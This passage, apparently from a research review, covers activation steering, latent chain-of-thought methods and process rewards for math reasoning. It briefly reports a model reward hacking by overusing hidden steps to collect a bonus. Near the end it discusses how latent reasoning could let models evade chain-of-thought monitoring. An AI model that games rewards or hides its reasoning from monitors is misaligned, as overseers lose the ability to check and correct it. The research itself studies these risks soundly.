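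The vector came from the first model and worked on the other two without changes. All three share an architecture and were trained on similar reasoning data, so this doesn't show that the vector would work on less closely related models.

In further tests with a limit of 1,024 tokens, SEAL scored 42.6%. Removing the topic raised this to 44.2%, filtering alone raised it to 49.6%, and doing both raised it to 50.4%, so most of the gain came from filtering. To check that the gain didn't come merely from using fewer points, Zhuang and colleagues built five vectors from the same number of randomly chosen keyword matches, and these averaged 42.5%. However, they chose the cutoff of eight out of ten using MATH-500 itself, so the advantage over SEAL may be slightly inflated.

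Much of the gain over the unsteered model seems to come from finishing within the token limit rather than from sounder reasoning. The unsteered baseline of 60.8% is probably low largely because the limit cuts off long solutions before they reach an answer. Sheng and colleagues measured 82.77% on MATH-500 for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model without steering, which is higher than the steered result here. Steering shortened the average response from 1,547 words to 1,008, and it added 32.2 points under the tighter token limit, compared with 17.6 points under the looser one.

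This would also explain why Sheng and colleagues got slightly better results by making models think for longer, while Zhuang and colleagues got much better results by making them reflect less. When the token budget is tight, stopping earlier can help more than checking again.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

To show that a vector has a specific effect, researchers need to compare it with random vectors of the same size, added at the same layer and positions. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) compared a backtracking vector with random noise, the average hidden state, an amplified copy of the model's own state, and vectors for other behaviours. The backtracking vector increased the use of "Wait" far more than any of these, but random noise also increased it noticeably. Without the comparison, the whole increase would have seemed to come from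 the backtracking direction.

Adding a vector also needs to be compared with using a good prompt, which may achieve the same thing more simply. When Zhuang and colleagues asked the model to reflect less, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 67.2%, over a third of the gain from their best vector. They tried only a few wordings, so a better prompt might have come closer to the vector's accuracy.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), a difference-of-averages vector brought Gemma-2-9B to 58.68% on GSM8K by making it consistently write "First". Prompting the model with that word worked about as well, and a prompt with eight worked examples did much better than any of the vectors.

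Researchers also need to choose the layer and strength using problems that are not in the final test. *RealControlBench* builds its vectors from 160 MATH-500 problems and chooses the settings on another 60. It then tests the chosen settings once on the remaining 280, and on two contest sets without further adjustment.

A test of reasoning has to check the steps. All the accuracy figures above for mathematics count correct final answers, so they don't show whether steering changed the share of false positives, which are correct answers reached through faulty steps. This matters most when a vector suppresses reflection, because the model may reach more answers within its token limit but leave more mistakes in the working.

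## Can control of hidden states respond to the step the model is on?

A fixed steering vector shifts the hidden states in the same way at every step, but not every step needs the same shift. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions*, warn that a vector that suppresses checking may interfere with a later step that requires checking. Less checking would save time in Solution A, where every line is correct, but it could stop the model from noticing the error in the first line of Solution B.

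The same vector can also have different effects at different points. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that a vector's effect on the output depends on the hidden state it is added to and on how later layers process the result. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) gives an example of a solution that took 17 steps without steering. Suppressing changes of approach after step 9 shortened it to 12 steps, while encouraging them after step 10 lengthened it to 45. All three versions reached the right answer.

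### Scoring a state before changing it

Methods that adapt to the current step mostly follow the same loop:

1. Read the hidden state.
2. Estimate whether the reasoning is going well.
3. Choose a change, which may be no change at all.
4. Apply it and let the model continue.

Suppose one number in the hidden state, x, tracks how much the model is checking its work, and the score 1 ÷ (1 + (x − 3)²) estimates how well the reasoning is going. The score is highest when x is 3.

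| Current state | Score now | After a fixed push of +1 | After a push of 1 towards higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, too little checking | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x = 5, too much checking | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The estimate serves as a step score, but it is computed from hidden states, while a PRM's score is computed from text. A step score used in training changes the model's weights and so affects future solutions, whereas this estimate affects only the solution in progress. As with a PRM's score, a high estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the step is valid.

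Some evidence suggests that hidden states contain useful information that the written answer lacks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes experiments that copied hidden states from a chain of thought into another run of the model. Some of these states led to the right answer even though the original chain had ended in a wrong one.

*CTRLS* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to control such states. It represents each reasoning step as a latent state and learns which state should come next, with a reward only when the final answer is right.

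### Moving towards a higher score

In *Latent Reward Steering*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a small reward model to estimate a solution's chance of success from the hidden states. In training, every token in a solution gets the same label, which records only whether the final answer was right. To simplify the task, a separate network condenses each hidden state into ten numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model, or five for a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

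The method intervenes when the estimated chance is low, or when the model was unsure of its previous token. It nudges the ten numbers in the direction that raises the score fastest, converts the change back into a change in the full hidden state, and lets the model continue. This happened at about 28% of tokens. The results for Open-Reasoner-7B include a version that intervened at every token:

| Test | Unsteered | Prompt to reason step by step | Five worked examples | Steered at every token | Steered selectively |
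|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| AMC23 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |

Each AIME gain is three problems, so a comparison of 398 pairs of solutions is more informative. In that comparison, steering corrected 17.3% of the answers and turned 7.8% from right to wrong. That difference is too large to be luck, but the main comparison includes neither a fixed vector nor random pushes of the same size, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using the reward model to choose the direction.

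In one AIME problem, nine players each choose chocolate, vanilla or strawberry. Every flavour must be chosen, with more players choosing chocolate than vanilla and more choosing vanilla than strawberry. The unsteered model considered only the 5–3–1 split and counted 504 assignments. With steering, it also counted the 6–2–1 and 4–3–2 splits and reached the correct total of 2,016.

By GPT-4o's assessment, course corrections were more frequent in steered solutions, but Li and colleagues did not check whether the steps became more valid. The reward model learned from final answers, so it could give high scores to states that lead to the false rule in Solution C. It also learned from whole sequences of states but scores one state at a time during use, a mismatch Li and colleagues acknowledge.

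### Reusing corrections from earlier problems

Shi and colleagues avoid training a reward model. Their method, STIR, builds a library of corrections from the model's own attempts:

1. Sample several solutions to each training problem, and score them for a right answer and for brevity.
2. At each paragraph break, subtract the average hidden state of the low-scoring solutions from that of the high-scoring ones. The result is a corrective vector.
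3. Store the vector with the average low-scoring state, so that the method can look it up when a similar state occurs. Store the average high-scoring state with an instruction to do nothing.
4. Keep a varied selection of useful entries.

When the model solves a new problem, STIR looks up entries for similar states at each decision point. It tries the best candidates on a short stretch of text and measures how much each raises the model's confidence in what it writes. It then applies the best one, or none if the evidence is weak. Without this preview, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.0% to 81.0%, below the 85.2% it scored without steering. But a model can be very confident in a false rule, so higher confidence doesn't show that a step is valid.

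These are average accuracies on four mathematics tests and two tests of general knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed vector (SEAL) | Majority vote | STIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.9% | 45.2% | 55.9% | 53.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.9% | 72.7% | 74.5% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 45.9% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.0% | 56.4% | 55.3% | 59.4% |

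STIR beat SEAL's fixed vector on every model, but SEAL may not have worked as intended here. It is meant to shorten reasoning, yet it made the 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions longer. The comparison with voting is also uneven, because voting used about 2.8 times as many tokens as a single attempt on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B but only about 1.5 times as many on Qwen2.5-3B, where the sampled solutions must have been unusually short.

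The gains depend heavily on a few problems and on the steering strength. Judging from the scores, each AIME set had 20 problems and AMC23 had 30. If so, nine more correct answers on these sets account for about 85% of the improvement in Qwen2.5-3B's average. The figures above use a steering strength of 0.75. At a strength of 1, three of the four models did worse than with no steering.

### Steering towards progress

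*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPS, which uses labels for individual steps, whereas STIR learns from whole solutions. SPS is meant to increase the chance that at least one of several attempts at a problem is correct.

To build their vectors, they had a model solve 200 problems and found the step boundaries where it was least certain how to continue. At each boundary, the model wrote 32 possible next steps. They removed near-duplicates and had GPT-5.6 judge the rest. GPT-5.6 labeled a step positive only if it was essentially valid and made substantial progress, so the label combines two of the meanings a step score can have. Two reviewers with doctoral-level training in computer science both accepted 86.5% of a sample of the labels and the reasons GPT-5.6 gave for them. The reviewers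 saw those reasons before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree.

SPS subtracts the average hidden state of the unproductive steps from that of each productive step to get a set of directions. It groups these by the kind of state in which they arose, leaving about 50 vectors for a 4-billion-parameter model. When the model reaches a step boundary where it is uncertain on a new problem, SPS finds the closest group and picks one of its vectors at random. It applies the vector until the end of that step, more strongly when the model is less certain.

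The figures below average six mathematics tests. LED is another method for making attempts more varied, which uses predictions from the model's intermediate layers.

| Model | Unsteered, one attempt | SPS, one attempt | Unsteered, any of four | LED, any of four | SPS, any of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1% | 53.1% | 61.1% | 65.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 69.7% | 72.4% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
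| Qwen3-8B | 67.6% | 71.0% | 75.2% | 79.0% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.6% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 81.3% | 84.4% |

The results are consistent across the four model sizes, although three of the tests have only 30 problems each. On Qwen3-4B with four tries, about four-fifths of the gain over unsteered attempts comes from those three tests.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues also tested directly whether the vector needs to suit the current state. They kept the vectors but shuffled the groups, so that SPS often used a vector from the wrong kind of state. This hurt more than removing any other part of the method. On Qwen3-1.7B, SPS had raised average success within four attempts over nine tests from about 63% to 70%, and the shuffle removed about half of that rise. Matching the vector to the state therefore helps, but even badly matched vectors seem to help somewhat, perhaps because they add variety.

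### Choosing a correction before the solution begins

The method in *PILOT* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts to the question but not to each step. DeepSeek-V3.1 writes hints for problems that a smaller model fails to solve. The researchers keep a problem if the hint enables the smaller model to solve it, but discard it if the hint gives away the answer even without the question. They then train a small network to predict, from the question alone, the average hidden state that the hint would produce. Further training adjusts the network to make correct solutions more likely.

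For a new question, this network produces one vector, and PILOT places it at an extra position after the question. The model can refer to it throughout the solution, but the vector doesn't change if the model makes a mistake. The MATH-500 scores below include LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, using the same selected problems:

| Model | Unsteered | LoRA | PILOT |
|---|---|---|---|
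| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.2% | 47.2% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.6% | 47.9% | 51.6% |

The smallest model gained 8.9 points, which is the widely advertised figure, and the other two gained about 4. Using the same vector for every question brought the smallest model to 47.7%, so about half of its gain came from adapting the vector to the question.

*Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (Hsu and Yao, 2026) presents ReLAR, a method that can make up to three corrections before the model writes anything. ReLAR condenses the question's hidden states into a short summary. One controller then sets the number of corrections, from zero to three, and another sets the direction and size of each.

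Reinforcement learning trains both controllers. The basic reward for a refinement is the increase in the log probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty of 0.02. If a refinement raises that probability from 0.10 to 0.15, its reward is 0.41 − 0.02 = 0.39. This is a progress reward like the one Setlur and colleagues proposed for written steps, but it applies to changes in a hidden state.

ReLAR also trains the language model itself, so the fair baseline is the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. These are the results for Gemma-2B, where GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with more difficult numbers:

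| Version | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 48.52% | 29.14% |
| Fixed number of refinements | 63.84% | 36.52% |
| Learned number | 66.72% | 42.28% |
| Learned direction, one refinement | 60.21% | 33.85% |
| Learned number and direction | 68.45% | 41.06% |

On GSM8K, the fixed version accounts for about three-quarters of the gain. On GSM-Hard, adding learned directions to a learned number of refinements slightly lowered accuracy. Some of the improvement may come from the extra trainable parts rather than from adapting to each question. The paper describes its results as averages over three random seeds but elsewhere gives a single fixed seed, so it is unclear how much they vary between runs.

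### Correcting a verifier before it writes its critique

The same approach can improve the model that judges the steps. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, studied language models that write a paragraph critiquing each step of a solution. They suspected that a model often leans towards accepting or rejecting a step before it begins the paragraph, and then writes a critique to match.

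To find this leaning, they had a verifier write 16 critiques of each of 500 flawed solutions. They kept the solutions for which some critiques found the exact error and others accepted everything. They then took the hidden states at the blank line just before the paragraph about the faulty step. Subtracting the average state before a false acceptance from the average before a correct rejection gave a "strict" vector. A similar comparison on correct solutions gave a "lenient" one.

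In one case, a solution simplified x − 16 + 100 − 25 to x + 44, and the unsteered verifier repeated the mistake. With the strict vector, the verifier redid the arithmetic and got the correct result, x + 59. On the MATH portion of ProcessBench, the best setting of the strict vector cut false acceptances by Qwen3-8B by a third, and the lenient vector cut false rejections by more than half. This is good evidence that the hidden state before a critique influences the verdict, but not that it already determines the verdict.

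Applying the strict vector everywhere also makes the verifier reject more sound solutions. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict from the verifier's hidden states whether a solution is correct. Their method, VerifySteer, uses the strict vector if the solution is probably flawed, the lenient one if it is probably correct, and neither if the classifier is unsure. At each blank line, it intervenes only if the hidden state doesn't already point in the chosen direction.

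The table gives F1 scores and the computation per solution in trillions of operations. The votes use four critiques on ProcessBench and eight on Hard2Verify.

| Verifier and test | One critique | Vote | VerifySteer | Computation, vote | Computation, VerifySteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | 25.1 | 26.0 | 29.7 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | 69.9 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 84.1 | 21.2 |
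| Qwen3-8B with thinking, Hard2Verify | 29.1 | 31.2 | 33.4 | 545.2 | 77.7 |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | 41.5 | 42.7 | 51.1 | 62.1 | 9.9 |

For the Qwen models, the single critiques already use a prompt for stricter judgement, so steering improves on what that prompt achieves. It also matches or beats voting with much less computation. Voting does little to correct a consistent tendency to accept flawed steps, as the results for the olympiad graders also showed. FARE-20B was already specially trained as a verifier, so steering can add to the benefits of such training too. Even with steering, it found the error in only 37.3% of flawed Hard2Verify solutions, up from 28.5%.

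VerifySteer has an advantage over voting because it learns from about 11,000 solutions with step labels and its classifier adds a second check. Some of the gain may come from that check rather than from the vectors.

### Is it better than more samples or a better prompt?

For models that write solutions, SPS offers the cleanest comparison at equal compute. In a test on AIME 2024, it used the same number of attempts as the unsteered model, about 3% fewer tokens and slightly less time, but preparing the vectors required many judgements from GPT-5.6. The same judgements could have trained a PRM to choose among ordinary attempts, but the study doesn't test that alternative.

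Latent Reward Steering took 35% longer per problem. The extra time is too short for a second full attempt, but the model could have used it to write longer solutions. The main tests stopped every solution at 4,000 tokens, so it would have been useful to compare steering with the unsteered model at a limit of about 5,400 tokens.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues compared PILOT with giving the same kind of help in words. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.0% unsteered, 72.2% after training to write its own hints, 72.6% when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote a hint for each question, and 75.2% with PILOT, which adds only 0.2% to the running time. However, DeepSeek's hints involved no extra training of the smaller model, whereas PILOT's network was trained to produce correct solutions.

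All of these experiments used models with about 1 to 20 billion parameters. Zhang, Shang and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models, and Li and colleagues tested two sizes of one model. The evidence for each method comes from the group that developed it. For the methods that steer a solver, the main results measure correct answers rather than valid steps, so they don't establish a gain in verified accuracy.

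Step-by-step control is also possible without access to hidden states. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a separate controller to choose a strategy at each step and write a short phrase that guides the solver. Training rewards the controller for correct answers and for how well it uses a token budget. Because the controller works through text, the approach could also apply to commercial models whose hidden states users can't access.

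## Can reasoning that is never written down be supervised?

A PRM can score only what a model writes. If the model computes its answer without writing the steps down, step rewards may improve the text without changing how the model reaches its answers. One sign of such unwritten computation is that the small model discussed earlier could often produce the right answer with no working, especially on problems where its written solution contained a miracle step.

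### Written steps that the answer does not depend on

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much each written step affects a model's answer. They cut a solution off after the step, added the words "The final result is", and recorded the probability of the model's eventual answer. Then they slightly changed the numbers in the step and measured again. They ran this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too.

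Take the second line of Solution A, x − 6 = 1, with invented probabilities:

| Earlier line | Chance of 7 after x − 6 = 1 | Chance of 7 after x − 6 = 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Also changed | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The step's score is the average size of the two differences, here 0.275. The first row alone would make the line look almost useless, because the model can work out the same equation from the line before it.

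On MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a 2026 model, scored 0.005 or less, compared with nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Most are intermediate calculations, but some are checks. In one example, after the researchers altered the earlier numbers, a model wrote a correct check, then ignored it and gave a wrong answer.

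A low score doesn't prove that a step is useless, because the model has to answer immediately after the step in this test, and an early step may matter only because later steps build on it. If the model has a 1% chance of answering correctly after its first line whether or not the numbers in that line are right, the line scores zero. Later steps did tend to score higher, as we would expect from this explanation.

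Deleting steps gives better evidence. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's solutions and asked it to answer from the rest, the model kept most of its accuracy. Its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own shortened solutions. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average solution shrank from 732 tokens to 488. This is a cut of one third, although the paper's abstract gives 66%.

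### Is the real reasoning hidden?

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, makes the strongest case that models reason in their hidden states rather than in the text they write. Wang compares three explanations for why models do better when they write out their working. The reasoning might happen in the text, it might happen in the hidden states while the text shows only part of it, or the model might simply benefit from more computation.

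Several findings support the view that reasoning happens in hidden states. Classifiers that read these states can predict whether an answer will be right before the model has finished writing it, so the model can stop early with little or no loss of accuracy. Steering a few internal features can also improve answers without any written working. However, on some tasks a model keeps much of the benefit of a chain of thought when meaningless filler replaces the words, which supports the explanation that a chain of thought helps by allowing extra computation.

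Wang also tested the explanations against each other. On a revised version of GSM8K, corrupting the written steps while preserving the relevant hidden states did 4.9 percentage points less damage than corrupting the hidden states while preserving the steps. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents and the model had to rely on a written search plan, corrupting the written steps did 1.9 points more damage. On MATH, methods that only added computation, such as sampling several solutions and voting, beat the next-best approach by 3.4 points.

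Wang proposes hidden reasoning as a default assumption, not a universal rule. The MATH result doesn't settle whether reasoning about harder mathematics happens in the text or in the hidden states. Sampling more solutions produces more of both, so its success doesn't show where the reasoning happens.

### Feeding the hidden state back in

If much of the computation is hidden, a model might be able to reason without writing out its steps. Normally, a model converts its last hidden state into a token and takes that token as its next input. In latent reasoning, it takes the hidden state itself as the next input and repeats this several times before writing an answer.

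Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known version, Coconut. Training begins with ordinary written solutions and replaces their steps from the front. With two hidden vectors per step, Solution A would change like this:

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Line 1, line 2, line 3, answer |
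| 1 | 2 vectors, line 2, line 3, answer |
| 2 | 4 vectors, line 3, answer |
| 3 | 6 vectors, answer |

At each stage, training scores only the remaining text, so the vectors don't have to represent the lines they replaced, as long as they help the model predict that text.

On GSM8K, a small GPT-2 model trained this way scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% with written steps and 16.5% with no steps. Skipping the gradual stages cut the score to 14.4%. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of invented categories, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% with written steps. Hao and colleagues suggest that one vector can represent several possible next steps, whereas a written step commits the model to one.

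Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, offer an explanation for the weak arithmetic. Choosing a word removes small errors, because a slightly inaccurate hidden state can still produce exactly "7". A vector that goes straight back into the model keeps its error. In their analysis, each step adds new noise and multiplies the existing error by a factor L, so after M steps:

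expected squared error = (1 − L^(2M)) ÷ (1 − L²) × expected squared error of one step

With L = 1.1, the expected squared error after six steps is about ten times that of one step. But Zou and colleagues prove that written reasoning is unaffected only by errors too small to change a word. An error that does change a word, as in the first line of Solution B, carries into the later steps in the same way.

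*CODI* (2025) replaces Coconut's stages with a single round of training in which one model learns two tasks. As the teacher, it writes out its steps, and as the student, it uses a few hidden vectors instead. Training minimizes a weighted sum:

loss = α × teacher's loss + β × student's loss + γ × difference between their hidden states

The last term compares the student's and teacher's hidden states at a key token next to the answer. The student therefore learns to reach a state similar to the teacher's, but the hidden steps before it have no targets of their own.

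Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, passes its hidden state through the same block of layers several times before it chooses a token. Increasing the number of passes, called the depth, gives the model more computation without adding parameters or text.

### Grading hidden steps by turning them into text

Ren (2025), in *LSRL*, applied process rewards to Huginn's loop. The method works as follows:

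1. The model produces eight solutions to a problem at depth 8 and stores the hidden state after each pass.
2. The model's output layers turn every stored state into text, as if the loop had stopped there.
3. GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, scores each text for quality and for progress towards a solution.
4. The scores become part of a GRPO reward.

The reward for each solution is:

reward = 0.7 × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + 0.3 × discounted sum of the eight step scores

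In one problem, John cuts down 30 trees and makes 25 planks from each. A table takes 15 planks and sells for $300, and he pays $3,000 for labour. After training, the text from the third pass counted each of the 750 planks as a $300 table and gave a profit of $222,000. By the eighth pass, the model had divided the planks into 50 tables and reached the correct profit of $12,000.

Ren trained on 500 GSM8K problems and compared these versions:

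| Version | Depth | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 8 | 13.49% | 5.61% | 24.07% |
| Outcome reward | 8 | 14.54% | 6.32% | 24.62% |
| Outcome and step rewards | 8 | 17.76% | 6.94% | 26.13% |
| No reinforcement learning | 32 | 24.87% | 11.24% | 27.97% |

On GSM8K, adding step rewards raised accuracy by 3.2 points over the outcome reward alone. The total gain of 4.3 points closed a little over a third of the gap to the depth-32 model, which uses four times the computation in the loop. At depth 4, the method raised accuracy only from 8.36% to 8.59%. Ren suggests that four passes produce too little meaningful reasoning to grade.

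The method's feedback is less precise than its step scores suggest. GRPO receives one total score for each solution, so training doesn't identify which pass went wrong. The grader is also given the correct answer and checks every text against it, so the step scores partly reward reaching the answer early.

The weights in the formula also understate the influence of the step scores. Each step score can be as high as 1, so the discounted sum can reach 7.7 and contribute 2.3 to the reward, far more than the 0.7 for a correct answer. A wrong solution with step scores of 0.8 would receive 1.85, while a right one with step scores of 0.4 would receive 1.63. However, the model can't raise its reward by adding steps, because the depth is fixed.

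Turning a hidden state into text can also misrepresent it. The output layers may leave out information that later passes would use. Generating the text may also add reasoning that the state did not contain, because the model keeps computing as it writes each token. In Ren's example, the final output was a numbered written solution, so some of the improvement may have come from better written steps. Ren warns that the grader sometimes misses errors, such as confusing planks with tables, and that the model might learn to use wording that the grader scores highly.

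### Do the hidden steps do any work?

Rewarding hidden steps is useful only if the answer depends on them. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does for four methods in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* Coconut and CODI provide weak supervision because neither gives individual hidden steps a target. The other two provide strong supervision. SIM-CoT trains each hidden step so that a decoder can reconstruct the matching written step from it, and CoLaR trains the hidden steps to match averages over short stretches of the written solution.

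Cui and colleagues added very large random noise to the hidden reasoning just before the model gave its answer. For comparison, they did the same to the last token of a written chain of thought. These are the accuracies for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

| Method | GSM8K, normal | GSM8K, noise | ProsQA, normal | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 36.97% | 20.61% | 99.40% | 99.40% |
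| CODI | 55.57% | 27.45% | 100.00% | 99.60% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.03% | 10.08% | 100.00% | 97.60% |
| CoLaR | 25.23% | 3.32% | 98.20% | 60.92% |
| Written steps | 61.74% | 0.03% | 90.60% | 0.40% |

On ProsQA, removing the hidden steps made almost no difference to how well three of the four latent methods performed, so a search through hidden steps can't explain most of their success on these puzzles. Training with hidden steps may still have taught the models something they could use without those steps. On GSM8K, CODI solved around 30% of problems with no hidden steps, while CoLaR solved almost none.

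The comparison with written steps is less informative. Noise on a single token is unlikely to erase a whole written solution, so a fall to almost zero suggests that the noise disrupted the model more generally. The results for the latent methods may partly reflect the same disruption.

Cui and colleagues conclude that strong supervision reduces shortcuts but leaves the model fewer possibilities to explore. With GPT-2, an improved version of Coconut gave an average of 15.8 different answers in 100 samples per GSM8K problem, while CoLaR gave only 3.2. But with Llama, CoLaR gave more different answers than CODI (7.6 against 6.4), so this trade-off may not be general. Variety also didn't ensure accuracy. With GPT-2, the improved Coconut found the right answer at least once in 100 samples for 69% of problems, but a majority vote was right for only 39%.

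*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the steps individually by setting one of six hidden vectors to zero in Coconut and CODI models and letting the rest of the computation continue. On GSM8K, this changed 10–20% of answers or more for several models, and zeroing the middle steps often had the largest effect. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Stronger base models were less sensitive.

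They also traced how a change in one step affected the later ones. Each written step mainly influenced the next one, but early hidden steps often influenced the last step directly. This is a problem for an ordinary PRM, which judges each step as part of a sequence. A grader that decoded the third hidden step might find nothing wrong with it, even though the first was pushing the model towards a wrong answer.

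Hidden steps can contain meaningful information that the model barely uses. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that a linear formula could largely recover the hidden states of written steps from those of latent ones. They also adjusted the latent vectors to improve accuracy, and their best adjustment raised Coconut on Qwen3-8B from 50.4% to 52.2% on GSM8K. But removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Chang and colleagues see the vectors as faithful, compressed reasoning steps, but the removal test suggests that most answers didn't depend on them.

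### A model that switches between words and vectors

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that hidden steps matter. Its model, SWITCH, is a version of Qwen3-8B that writes ordinary text but can produce one special marker to begin a few hidden steps and another to end them.

The reinforcement learning method GRPO adjusts the probabilities of the tokens a model chooses, but a hidden vector has no such probability because the model computes it without choosing among alternatives. Yang and colleagues therefore apply GRPO only to the written tokens. Because these include the markers, the training can teach the model when to use hidden steps, but it shapes the steps themselves only indirectly. They are shaped mostly by an earlier stage of training similar to Coconut's.

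SWITCH scored 79.3% on MATH-500, well above earlier methods of this kind and slightly below the 80.6% that the same base model scored after training on fully written solutions. SWITCH still wrote 1,721 tokens per problem, compared with 2,079 for the model trained on fully written solutions, so most of its reasoning remained visible.

To test the hidden steps, Yang and colleagues selected problems that the model had solved correctly while using them. They then interfered with those steps in three ways:

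| Change to the hidden steps | Accuracy on selected problems | Accuracy on all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each state with zeros | 33.3% | 42% |
| Replace each state with a random vector of equal size | 90.5% | 72% |
| Skip the hidden steps | 81.0% | 70% |

Accuracy on the selected problems was 100% before any change because of how the researchers chose them. Since it then fell to 33.3%, Yang and colleagues conclude that the hidden steps perform an important computation specific to the problem.

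The results with random vectors suggest the opposite, because these vectors contain no information about the problem, yet accuracy fell by only 9.5 points. Across all problems, accuracy with random vectors was about the same as the 72.6% the paper reports for this training run without interference. A vector of zeros is an unusual input, so it may disrupt the model instead of just removing information. That would explain why zeroing the states lowered accuracy far more than skipping the steps.

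Skipping the steps lowered accuracy by 19 points on the selected problems, so the steps may have helped with a few of them. But the sample may be only 21 problems, because the three percentages exactly match 7, 19 and 17 correct answers out of 21. In that case, skipping the steps led to four fewer correct answers, and the random vectors led to two fewer.

A model can also learn to overuse hidden steps during training. The reward included a bonus for correct answers that used them. After about 1,200 updates, the model began using them on every problem, eventually about 13 times per problem, while its average reward gradually fell. Yang and colleagues treat this as reward hacking and used the model from update 800.

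### What a supervisor can still check

Neither a person nor an ordinary PRM can read a hidden vector. A supervisor could decode the vectors into text, as LSRL does, or train a classifier on them, but either tool could be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Using the decoded text as a reward could also teach the model to produce states that decode into good explanations while it reaches its answers some other way.

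Written steps can also mislead a supervisor. Zhao and colleagues warn that someone monitoring a model through its chain of thought may be reading steps that had no effect on the answer. If so, a supervisor loses less information than it seems when the steps are hidden.

The best reply is that some tasks are too complex for a model to complete without writing the steps down. Wang cites research by Emmons and colleagues, who found that models struggle to evade monitoring when a harmful task requires written reasoning. The text is then part of the computation, so a monitor is more likely to see the important steps. Latent reasoning could remove that advantage if it let models do such tasks without writing.

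Written steps are also useful in mathematics because a grader can check them even if they played no part in finding the answer. A proof's validity does not depend on how the model found it. If a model reasons in vectors and writes only an answer, a grader can check only that answer, so the model's verified accuracy cannot be measured. Writing a proof afterwards would use up much of the time that hidden reasoning was meant to save. Rewarding that proof would also train the model to write good proofs, whether or not its hidden steps were sound.

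## How much of the gain remains when the outside help is removed?

A model that scores well with a verifier, a hint or a revision routine may have learned a general solution pattern, or it may need the help every time. Four kinds of test can help distinguish these cases. Suppose a model has a formula sheet in its prompt and correctly works out that a train travelling at 60 km/h for 3 hours covers 180 km.

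| Test | Example | If the model has a schema | If it depends on the help or on familiar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the help | The same problem without the formula sheet | Still answers 180 | Often fails |
| Change the surface | A tap supplies 60 litres an hour for 3 hours | Still answers 180 | Often fails |
| Change the structure | The same tap runs while 20 litres an hour drain away | Answers 120 | Repeats the old pattern and answers 180 |
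| Give misleading help | A hint to divide the rate by the time | Ignores the hint and answers 180 | Follows the hint and answers 20 |

Passing one test isn't enough, because a model that had memorized the answer would pass the first. The false rule in Solution C could pass the first two, because a model can store it in its weights and apply it to any wording, and it gives the right answer whenever the x coefficients differ by one. Only a change of structure, such as 4(x − 2) = 2x + 2, shows that the rule is false. Failures can also be ambiguous, since a model may know the right pattern but misread an unfamiliar wording.

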